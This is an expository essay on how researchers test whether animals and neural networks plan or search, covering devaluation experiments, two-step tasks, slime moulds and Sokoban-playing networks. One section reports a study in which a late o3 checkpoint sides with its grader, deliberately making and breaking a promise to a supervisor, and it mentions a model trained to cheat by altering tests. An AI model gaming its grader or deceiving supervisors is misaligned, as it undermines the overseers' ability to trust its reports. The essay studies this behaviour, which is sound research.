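The difference is short-lived. With α = 0.1, each press of A lowers Q(A) by a tenth, whether the lever delivers worthless food or no food. After seven presses Q(A) is about 4.8, and the agent with cached values switches to B too. A researcher therefore has to look at the first few presses, or begin with two outcomes of equal value, so that unrewarded pressing lowers both cached values at the same rate.

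### Breaking the causal link

The second experiment, contingency degradation, tests whether the animal is sensitive to the causal link. One measure of that link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never gets one otherwise, so ΔP = 0.1. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets in 10% of the seconds in which the rat does not press. Pressing produces a pellet as often as before, but ΔP is now 0 because the rat is just as likely to get one without pressing.

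Carruthers reports that Dickinson and colleagues found that rats press less as the causal connection between pressing and reward weakens. They also found that rats and people share an illusion. When a signal such as a sound accompanies the free rewards, which arrive without any action, both continue to act as though their own actions were producing the other rewards. A natural explanation is that they attribute the free rewards to the sound and the others to their actions.

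This is weaker evidence than devaluation provides, because the rat experiences the new arrangement while it is pressing. If an agent also cached a value for doing nothing, that value would rise, and the agent would press less without representing any cause. It could even show the illusion, because if it credited the signalled pellets to the sound, doing nothing in silence would still have a value of zero.

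### Is the causal condition too strict?

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned these conditions into a general requirement. They argued that explaining an animal's action by beliefs and desires requires experimental evidence that the animal acts from a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about.

They argued partly from omission schedules, in which an animal gets food only if it does not approach it. Animals often keep approaching, which suggests that they do not understand the effect of approaching. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that such an animal might still believe that approaching works. Chicks in one experiment reached a food bowl about 30% of the time, which might be often enough to sustain the belief.

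Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon. A small visual stimulus had reliably signalled food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. When it stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, yet this food made it resume pecking. The reply succeeds against Allen and Bekoff's explanation of this behaviour, although the published record shows only one bird.

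Allen and Bekoff also argued that no experiment can test in isolation whether an animal has a particular belief, because a failed prediction can always be explained by changing an assumption about what else the animal believes or wants. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and claim only that their criteria are useful in practice. They worry more about explanations that no evidence could count against, which would let researchers attribute beliefs even to sunflowers. They answer the complaint that their tests ignore an animal's evolutionary history by arguing that evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings. Researchers therefore have to create situations in which the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds. The same reasoning applies to a trained network and the situations it was trained on.

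Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, resists fixing any definition of this kind before the experiments are done. Early chemists recognized gold by its colour and density, but defining it by those properties would have decided in advance a question they could answer only by comparing many samples.

Carruthers accepts the rat experiments as evidence of reasoning but argues that animals can have beliefs and desires without passing such tests. Carruthers thinks Dickinson wrongly assumes that all other behaviour is either innate or conditioned. A desert ant, for example, keeps track of its position by combining the direction and distance of each stretch it walks, which is neither a fixed response nor a habit.

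In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers extends the argument to honeybees, which dance in the hive to tell other bees where food is. In one experiment, bees danced for sugar on a boat in the middle of a lake and for sugar on the shore at the same distance from the hive. Many recruits flew to the shore, but none flew to the boat. More recruits flew to the boat as the experimenters moved it toward the far shore. The recruits had never visited the boat, so a history of reward cannot explain their choice. They may have compared the reported place with a mental map and rejected dances that pointed to open water.

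These examples show that an animal can fail Dickinson's causal test without acting purely from habit. They are weaker evidence that the animal compares alternatives, because an ant's running total gives it only one direction home, and a bee could reject a dance by checking it once against its map.

The causal condition may still be stricter than the definition of an optimizer requires. A route planner has to predict where each move leads, but it doesn't need to have learned from experience that its own actions cause things. *On Being Simple Minded* describes an experiment in which rats explored a maze and found food in a small dark room and a large white one. The next day, outside the maze, they received food in a different white room and shocks in a different dark one. Back in the maze a day later, they went straight to the white room, though no one had trained them to perform a particular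 action for a particular outcome. If they could not see into the rooms when they chose, they must have combined their memory of the maze with the new value of dark rooms.

### Habits that look like plans

Many neuroscientists adopted the two-step task because they wanted a test like devaluation that would produce many choices. In each trial the subject first chooses between actions A and B. A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and B does the reverse. In each state the subject chooses between two more actions, either of which may earn a reward. The probability that each of these actions is rewarded changes gradually.

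The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose that both states start with a value of 0.5, and that a subject chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of *b* rises to 0.75. A planner then computes

V(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
V(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

and switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to *b*. An agent that caches the value of its first action credits the reward to A and repeats it.

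Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of agent and found that planning did not increase reward. The planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and the agent with cached values on 55.8%. They then made the task more predictable, as one would need to do for animals. Common transitions now occurred 80% of the time, each second-stage state offered only one action, and one of these states gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the two swapping every 50 trials. In this version, the planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the other agent on 59.4%.

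But the simpler task also made it easier to imitate planning. One simulated agent learned a fixed list of four rules:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

This agent switches to B after a rare transition takes it from A to a reward in *b*. A planner would do the same, but this agent never predicts where either action leads. Only the most recent trial affects its choice, so a researcher can distinguish it from a planner by testing whether earlier trials also have an effect.

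A more sophisticated agent keeps a belief state, the probability that *a* is currently the better state, and updates it after every trial. It usually chooses A when *a* is more likely to be better and B otherwise. It earned about as much as the planner, and the standard analyses gave very similar results for both agents. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting detailed models to ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas human subjects in the original task typically complete about 200 trials.

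Akam and colleagues doubt that most published human results come from such habits, since the subjects had little practice and knew the task's structure in advance. But after much longer training, people keep making choices that look planned even when a demanding second task distracts them, perhaps because a sophisticated habit has replaced their planning.

Some behaviour falls between habitual and goal-directed. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* (2016) reports evidence from a three-step task that people plan a limited number of steps ahead and use cached values for later steps. Someone who decides this way might respond at once when the next outcome loses its value but overlook the same change several steps away.

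### Changes that separate a rule from a recomputation

Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b* and B to *a*. The four-rule list then fails, because a reward in *a* no longer means that A is the better choice. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task with such reversals. The reversals make habits harder to use but do not exclude them, because a subject could still learn a more complicated rule that depends on both which state is rewarded and which action leads there.

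A neural network can pass a devaluation test using stored rules more easily than a rat can, because it can practise for millions of trials. If it encounters thousands of devaluations in training, it can learn a response to each kind. When its input shows that food is worthless, it may press B by following another stored rule.

A better test combines changes that training kept apart. Return to the levers, with food worth 10 from A and water worth 5 from B, and suppose that a network's input includes the current values and wiring. Its training covers two changes:

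- When food is worthless, the network should press B for water.
- When the levers' outputs are swapped, it should press B for food.

After training, the researcher makes both changes at once. Each rule selects B, but B now gives worthless food and A gives water. An agent that recomputes finds V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 0, and presses A.

A further test adds a third outcome, such as juice. The researcher could teach the network the value of juice in a setting without levers, then make one of the levers deliver it. An agent that recomputes can use the new value immediately, whereas a stored rule about food and water does not apply. A network with a stored rule broad enough to cover juice could also pass. As with new maze layouts, the evidence for recomputing grows stronger as the number of untrained combinations exceeds what a stored list could plausibly hold.

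### CoinRun as an accidental test

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a study of a version of this problem called goal misgeneralization, in which a network remains competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. Their best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

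Moving the coin is like an unplanned revaluation, because reaching the right-hand end of the level no longer earns a reward. An agent that keeps running there resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food. The comparison is imperfect, because moving the coin changes which actions lead to it but not its value.

Running past the coin also doesn't show that the agent acts from habit. It might have been planning a route to the wrong goal, like the hypothetical maze agent that plans routes to red objects instead of doors. To find out, researchers would have to change something that mattered to the agent itself, which they would first need to identify.

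### Teaching o3 what its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, designed a test for language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

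The researchers studied checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. One late checkpoint answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and shown stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

Putting such information in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a model may treat it as false or detect the experiment. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models further on invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that presented a false fact as true. The documents described what graders and people preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to copy.

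Teaching a model only about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose it learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and begins to use them. It might want to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and taught them opposite conflicts. In one copy the grader G preferred a feature f and another authority D preferred its opposite, and in the other copy these preferences were reversed. They measured

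grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f − rate of f when D prefers f.

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The researchers first used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in every possible pair, training 36 separate copies of each of four checkpoints. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, reports that, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, all the gaps should have grown. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and a task about promises, and the evidence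 was mixed on two other evaluations.

In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
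|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before this extra training, but almost never after learning the opposite. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either version of the training than before it, perhaps because documents about honesty made promises more salient regardless of what they said about the grader. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, the difference between the two versions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

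To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, however, the result for the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but the check does not fully confirm the method.

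They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had taught it to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2.

The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The models sometimes failed to recall the documents in the middle of a task, so a negative result would be hard to interpret, as it is with rats that have not tasted the food again.

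### How close this comes to devaluation

In both the o3 experiment and the rat test, researchers changed information relevant to an action without rewarding or punishing the action itself, then observed whether behaviour changed. A habit of breaking promises that past reward had strengthened, and that did not depend on any belief about the grader, would not produce a gap of 78 points.

The documents changed which action would earn the grader's approval, but if the late checkpoint was pursuing that approval, they did not make it less valuable. This is closer to swapping the outputs of two levers than to spoiling the food, so it mainly tests Dickinson's causal condition. To devalue the outcome, researchers would have to leave the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences intact but teach it that approval no longer matters, perhaps because scores can no longer affect its training. A model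 that sought approval only to avoid modification should then stop seeking it, while one that valued approval for its own sake might continue. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these two motives.

The experiment also faces the problem of sophisticated habits. Reinforcement learning trains a model on many tasks with different graders, so the model could learn the general rule "find out what the grader prefers and do that". When the grader prefers double quotation marks, following this rule requires no comparison of alternatives, just as the agent with a belief state on the two-step task goes straight from its belief to a choice. The model's honesty would still depend on the grader, so the safety concern applies whether or not the model searches.

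Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning looks more like a comparison. In one transcript from the promise task, it considers reporting honestly that it cannot finish, predicts that the tests would fail and the grader would mark this as a failure, and decides to make the promise and break it. It evaluates one option by its expected result and chooses another. But Højmark and colleagues selected this transcript as an illustration, and caution that a model's written reasoning often does not cleanly match what it does. They did not alter that reasoning, or the activations behind it, to test whether the choice depended on the comparison.

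## What counts as search inside a system

A comparison of options, like the one in o3's written reasoning, does no work if the model would have made the same choice however it came out. A definition of internal search therefore needs a causal condition as well as a list of ingredients. In the full sense, search has four parts:

- **Candidates.** The system generates at least two options, such as moves, routes or whole plans.
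- **Predicted consequences.** It works out what each option would lead to without carrying the option out.
- **Evaluation.** It scores the predicted results by a common standard.
- **A choice that depends on the scores.** It acts on the winning option, and would have acted differently if the scores had been different.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 definition of an optimizer, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". The 2019 definition requires candidates and an explicit objective but not predictions of consequences, which makes it hard to exclude ordinary networks. A network that labels pictures usually scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score, so it has candidates, scores and a choice that depends on them. So does an agent that compares the cached values of two levers. Neither the network nor the agent predicts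 what any option would lead to.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought the 2019 definition covered only half of what people mean by optimization. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two clusters, selection and control. A selection process can try many options, get a score for each, and output only the best. An algorithm searching for good network weights, for example, can try millions of bad ones and lose only time. A control process gets one course of action in the real world. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path, and every turn changes which turns it can make next.

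Selection and control also differ in how an observer can measure them. A selection process works from a definite set of options, so its output can be compared with a random member of that set. To measure a control process, the observer has to decide what would have happened without it. Chis-Ciure and Levin had to make this decision when they chose a random walk to compare with their amoeba.

A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back its moves, but it also searches, examining many possible continuations before each move. Demski considers search inside a controller the best known way to build a powerful controller. Such a controller can fail even when its search succeeds. For example, a system that plans its route on a map with a river missing may find the best route on that map and still end up in the river.

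Control can also be sophisticated without any search. Suppose a missile flies at 50 metres per second toward a target 300 metres due north that is moving east at 30. To meet the target, the missile must also move east at 30, which leaves

√(50² − 30²) = 40 metres per second

for the northward part of its flight. It will reach the target in 300/40 = 7.5 seconds. This missile has a represented goal, a model of how the target moves and a prediction of where they will meet. It has no candidates, because the formula gives a single direction. Demski points out that the 2019 definition would exclude a missile of this sort even though it reasons explicitly about how to reach an objective.

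In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained networks, separating inner optimizers that search from those that only control. For example, a recurrent network trained on many sets of slot machines can, with its weights frozen, try out a new set and settle on the machine that pays best. Its play improves as if it were still learning, but it would need only a running record of wins and a fixed rule for when to switch machines. Some readers objected that "inner controller" is just another name for a competent policy. They have a point, since Demski defines control by its results and leaves the mechanism open. The category is still useful for safety. Demski expected that such a network could be severely misaligned without ever planning to deceive anyone, though he cautioned that nobody understood inner optimizers well enough to be confident.

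The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related distinction between kinds of creature in the 1990s. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions in the world and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test their options in an inner model of the world and discard the bad ones, so a mistake that would have killed them happens only in the model. Both kinds generate options and keep the better ones, and both may behave well, but Popperian creatures add prediction, the second of the four parts.

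### A bacterium and a slime mould

A bacterium's cycle of running and tumbling closely resembles a simple optimization algorithm that takes a random step from its current solution and keeps the change if the score goes up. But the cell tests a direction by swimming in it. At 30 micrometres per second, a one-second run in the wrong direction takes it about 15 body lengths off course, whereas the algorithm can discard a bad step and return to where it was. If a planner applied the same run-and-tumble rule to a simulated cell and then acted on the best path it found, that would be internal search, because the trials would take place in a model rather than in the water.

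The slime mould *Physarum* is a harder case. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues spread pieces of it through a small maze, where the pieces fused into a single organism that filled every corridor. They then put food at two points. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends, leaving a thick tube that joined the food sources by close to the shortest route. At one fork, where one branch was about a fifth shorter than the other, the tube reliably took the shorter one. At another fork, where the lengths differed by only about 2%, tubes formed in each branch about equally often.

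A mathematical model that Atsushi Tero, Ryo Kobayashi and Nakagaki published in 2007 explains how this can happen. Fluid pulses through the tubes, and a tube that carries more fluid grows wider. Suppose two tubes of lengths L₁ and L₂ join the same two points, with pressure difference p between them. If D measures how easily fluid passes through a tube of a given length, the flow through tube i is Qᵢ = pDᵢ/Lᵢ. In the simplest version of the model, flow widens a tube and the tube otherwise shrinks at a steady proportional rate, so

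dDᵢ/dt = Qᵢ − Dᵢ = Dᵢ(p/Lᵢ − 1).

The proportional growth rate of tube 1 exceeds that of tube 2 by p(1/L₁ − 1/L₂), which is positive whenever tube 1 is shorter. The ratio D₁/D₂ therefore keeps rising until the longer tube is negligible. This advantage is about twelve times as large when tube 1 is 20% shorter as when it is 2% shorter, which helps explain why small irregularities could decide the outcome when the lengths are close.

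The slime mould comes closer to search than the bacterium does. Its candidate routes all exist at once and compete on a common measure, and the outcome depends on that competition, so Demski's word "selection" fits well. But the organism does not predict anything. It compares routes through the fluid in its own tubes, so it has to fill every route first. It could not choose a route through a maze it had only sensed from the entrance.

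### Search or a very large table

The alignment researcher Mark Xu has compared the problem of identifying search to the fact that different automata can accept the same strings. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes state. Suppose two automata both accept only strings with an even number of 1s. One has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The other has four states, tracks the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four, and accepts if the remainder is 0 or 2. They give the same answer for every string, so no test of inputs and outputs can show which one is running.

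A lookup table compiled from a search, like the stored list of moves for the 100-square maze, creates the same difficulty for planning. The agent carries out none of the four parts when it acts, yet it behaves exactly like a planner in every situation the table covers.

The usual reply is that such a table would be impossibly large for a varied task. Take a box-pushing puzzle on an open board of 36 squares, with three interchangeable boxes and three target squares. There are 7,140 ways to place the boxes, 33 squares left for the player, and 7,140 ways to choose the targets:

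7,140 × 33 × 7,140 ≈ 1.7 billion.

At one byte per entry, this table would fit on a cheap memory stick. With 100 squares, ten boxes and ten targets, the count becomes

(1.73 × 10¹³) × 90 × (1.73 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸,

before anyone adds an inner wall. No computer could store that many entries, let alone a neural network.

The reply therefore works for large tasks and fails for small ones, including many that researchers use in experiments. Even for large tasks, it rules out only a complete table. A network could cover many of the 10²⁸ situations with compact rules, such as never pushing a box into a corner that is not a target. Showing that a network has compressed its task is easier than showing that it did so by learning to search.

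### Past search stored as a fast response

Compact rules of this kind can come from search too. The researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimization, which works out an answer for the case at hand, from amortized optimization, which spreads the cost of earlier work over many later cases. If Q(s, a) measures how good action a would be in state s, a direct optimizer computes

a*(s) = the action a that maximizes Q(s, a)

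each time it has to act. An amortized one adjusts the parameters θ of a function f during training until f_θ(s) is close to a*(s) across the training situations. From then on it only evaluates f_θ(s), which takes the same short time for easy and hard cases. A lookup table is an extreme form of this, with one parameter for every situation and no ability to handle a new one.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, trained its network partly to predict the moves its own tree search would choose. Without search, playing the move it gave the highest probability, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055. That is a strong player, which shows that the network had learned much of what the search provided. But it had not learned everything. With search, the program was rated 5,185, and by the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would score about one point in 200,000 games.

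A chess master with one second to move relies largely on amortized search. Years of analysing positions have taught the master which moves look right, and a good one often comes to mind almost immediately. If the master plays it without considering another, there are no candidates to compare and no search happens at that moment. If two moves come to mind and the master looks one reply ahead before choosing, all four parts of search are present, though the search is tiny and the master judges the resulting positions by habit.

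Some alignment researchers argued in 2023 that trained networks will mostly work by combining many heuristics with some fragments of search. A textbook search repeats one procedure. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers and cannot send its activations back through the same layer, so it would have to learn a separate copy of the procedure for each repetition. It would usually do better to use those layers for heuristics. The researchers predicted that even networks trained on mazes or chess would not learn to apply a single procedure repeatedly. They also concluded that search would increase gradually as models improved, with no sharp point at which a network begins to optimize.

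The argument about layers is strongest for a network that must answer in a single pass. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, and a language model that writes out its reasoning can do something similar by reading its earlier output. Both could repeat a procedure many times without storing many copies of it. The prediction about gradual change is more persuasive, because each of the four parts can be present to different degrees. A network might consider three candidates or 3,000, look one step ahead or twenty, and evaluate the results precisely or roughly.

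### A system that switches between the two

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built a system in which nobody has to infer where reacting ends and searching begins. It has three components:

- A reactive policy, consisting of four neural networks. They turn the current situation directly into an action, and the spread in their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty.
- A planner that runs A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, on an accurate model of the task. It can make a short, medium or long plan.
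- A switch, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses between one reactive move and one of the plans. It receives the uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with a brief history of all three.

The planner has all four parts of search. The reactive networks learned by copying its moves, but they do not predict where a move leads. In tasks with a fixed set of moves, they give each move a probability and choose the most likely one, much as an image classifier picks a label. The switch that decides whether to plan is also reactive. Labiosa and Hanna made sure its inputs could be computed without search, since otherwise the decision would take as much computation as planning.

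Each move takes one unit of time, and planning k moves takes another 0.5k units. A ten-move plan takes 15 units in total, so reacting is faster if the reactive policy can reach the same place in fewer than 15 moves. The reactive networks had trained on only half of the layouts, so they did well on some tasks and poorly on others. The table gives the average combined time for planning and moving.

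| Task | With the switch | Always reacting | Best fixed plan length | Reactive share of the switch's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

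Planning governed a larger share of the behaviour than these percentages, because they count choices and one choice to plan covers many moves. Raising the penalty for planning made the switch choose the reactive policy more often, even in some situations where that policy chose poor moves.

Noise had a similar effect. When Labiosa and Hanna added slight randomness to the results of actions, the reactive share rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The agent carries out each plan to the end without checking where it is, so early errors disrupt every later step. In reactive mode, it checks before every move and can correct them. In this agent, the component that searches is less able to recover from a disturbance, which is a good reason not to use persistence as a test for search.

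In a further experiment with the box, door and maze tasks, the reactive networks kept training on the planner's output. The switch called the planner less and less, and eventually not at all. The system had replaced search with a fast learned response. Someone who watched only the sequence of moves could easily miss this change, although the pauses for planning would have disappeared. Since the standard experiments used only 20 layouts for each task, the networks may have needed little more than a compact lookup table. In an unfamiliar layout, their uncertainty would probably rise again, which could cause the switch to call the planner.

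### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour inner optimizers, and gave a simple model of why. Suppose training can apply a total amount P of optimization, measured in bits, to N tasks that each need a completely different policy. It can tune the network to each task separately, or it can give the network the ability to apply x bits of optimization by itself to whatever task it meets. Building that ability costs f(x), so the total optimization that benefits each task is

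(P − f(x))/N + x.

The tuning has to be divided among the tasks, but the network can apply its own search in full to every one.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x², an arbitrary function that rises steeply. The best value of x is then N/2. With two tasks, search raises the total for each task only from 50 to 50.5. With ten tasks, it raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on search, which doubles the total from 5 to 10.

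The weak point is the assumption that the tasks have nothing in common. Mazes share enough structure that keeping one hand on the wall solves many of them without search. Training can therefore spread the benefit of a good heuristic over all N tasks, just as it can with search.

The 2019 paper lists other influences on whether training produces search. A search procedure with a simple objective can take less space to describe than the long list of responses it would produce, so training that prefers compact solutions should favour search. Penalties on running time work against it, because looking up a response is quicker than working it out. Others doubt that gradient descent favours short descriptions in the relevant sense, since a large network has room for many heuristics and there is no obvious penalty for using that room.

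In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker, and explores this with a toy model. On each attempt, the model being trained either reasons about how to get reward or uses a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment can help in others. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more effective or improves quickly enough to catch up. Adding environments helps the approach whose benefits transfer better. A strategy that is very rare at first can still win, but it needs more environments, and the number required follows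 roughly a power law in the strategy's initial rarity. The toy model assumes that getting better at one approach never helps the other, which its author calls probably unrealistic.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar reason to expect general strategies: training reinforces them in more situations. It adds that reasoning may deteriorate if it is never used during training.

These arguments would apply to search if search transfers better than the alternatives. A planner that can solve one maze can often solve the next, unlike a list of moves. But variety favours any general method, including good heuristics and skills like arithmetic, which transfers widely and doesn't involve comparing plans. The switching experiment shows that repetition has the opposite effect. When the same 20 layouts keep coming back and thinking takes time, a system does best to stop searching once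 it has learned the answers.

### Signs that search leaves behind

Researchers look for traces of the search process, because neither a network's behaviour nor its training setup is enough to establish whether it searches. Four traces are especially useful, though something simpler than search could produce each of them.

| Sign | Why search would produce it | How it could arise without search |
|---|---|---|
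| Better results with more computation | The system has time to consider more candidates or look further ahead | Extra passes give a clearer picture of the situation, and a fixed rule then responds to it |
| Several candidate actions represented at once | The system has to hold the options it is comparing | The network is unsure which response fits, like a classifier torn between "wolf" and "dog" |
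| Backtracking | The system finds a flaw in one plan and returns to an earlier point to try another | Later processing corrects a first impression, or a reflex turns the agent around at a dead end |
| Success on problems larger than those in training | The same procedure can run for longer | A local rule, such as following the wall, works at any size |

How much a system gains from extra computation can reveal more than whether it gains at all. A system that tries every sequence of moves, with four options at each step, must check 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences to look ten steps ahead. Each further step multiplies the work by four, so doubling the computation adds only half a step. A network that marks the squares of a maze outward from the exit gains a whole step with every pass. In both cases, the extra computation should help most with problems whose solutions were just beyond the system's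 reach. If it helps equally with problems that need no lookahead, it is more likely improving the system's representation of the current board.

The absence of these signs is weak evidence against search. A system that finds a good plan on the first attempt does not need to backtrack, and one that does search may still fail on a larger maze because its fixed number of layers limits how deeply it can search.

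Stronger evidence comes from changing one part of the suspected search and leaving the others alone. Suppose a network seems to represent two routes and to favour the left one. A researcher could edit the predicted result of going left so that it ends at a wall, without changing the representation of the right-hand route or directly suppressing the action "left". If the network then goes right in many different layouts, its choice depends on a prediction about the route it gave up, which uncertainty between two reflexes would not explain. Researchers could try such edits on the network trained on Sokoban, because they can stop it between moves, give it extra time and read the plans it appears to be forming.

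## A network trained without planning that learned to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A good player has to foresee these mistakes many moves ahead, which has made Sokoban a common test for planning programs.

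In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network that became very good at Sokoban, although they gave it no planning procedure, no model of the rules and no examples of good play. Several teams have since studied networks of the same design, and one team can now describe much of how such a network computes its moves.

### Three layers and three passes

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The best-known version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through the whole stack three times before each move, making nine layers of computation in sequence. The resulting state carries over to the next move.

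Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a grid of activations with one position for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's activations from those in the 3-by-3 block around it, using the same small sets of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board. Information therefore travels one square per update, except through a shortcut that broadcasts a summary of the whole board.

Each level is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The training set has 900,000 levels. The network earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount at each step, 0.01 points in the original study and 0.1 in later ones, and it gets no reward for planning itself.

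After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network and 84% for an architecture with a built-in component for simulating future moves. DRC(3,3) also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained on levels with four.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. To test the network's use of extra time, they blocked up to its first ten actions, so that it processed the same board repeatedly before it could move. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve.

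Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) at the research organization FAR.AI and found a similar gain. In levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The extra time kept it from making a push that looked useful but left the level unsolvable.

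They also noticed that the agent often walked in a small circle, touching no box, and returned to where it had started. Every step costs points, so this looks like a waste. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that training had taught the network to delay so that it could compute for longer, and they tested this in several ways:

- Most of the 13,702 circles they recorded began within the first five steps of a level, before any irreversible push.
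- Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new networks with a waiting action that cost less than moving, the networks waited more, while the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed about the same.

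The third result is the most persuasive because it shows that the agent usually didn't need to move. Labiosa and Hanna gave their system a separate switch to decide when to plan, whereas this agent learned to pause from training on reward alone. But a gain from extra computation does not prove that a network searches, so researchers still had to find out what changed inside it.

### Reading a plan and rewriting it

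Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in another DRC(3,3) that they had trained themselves. For every square, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never".

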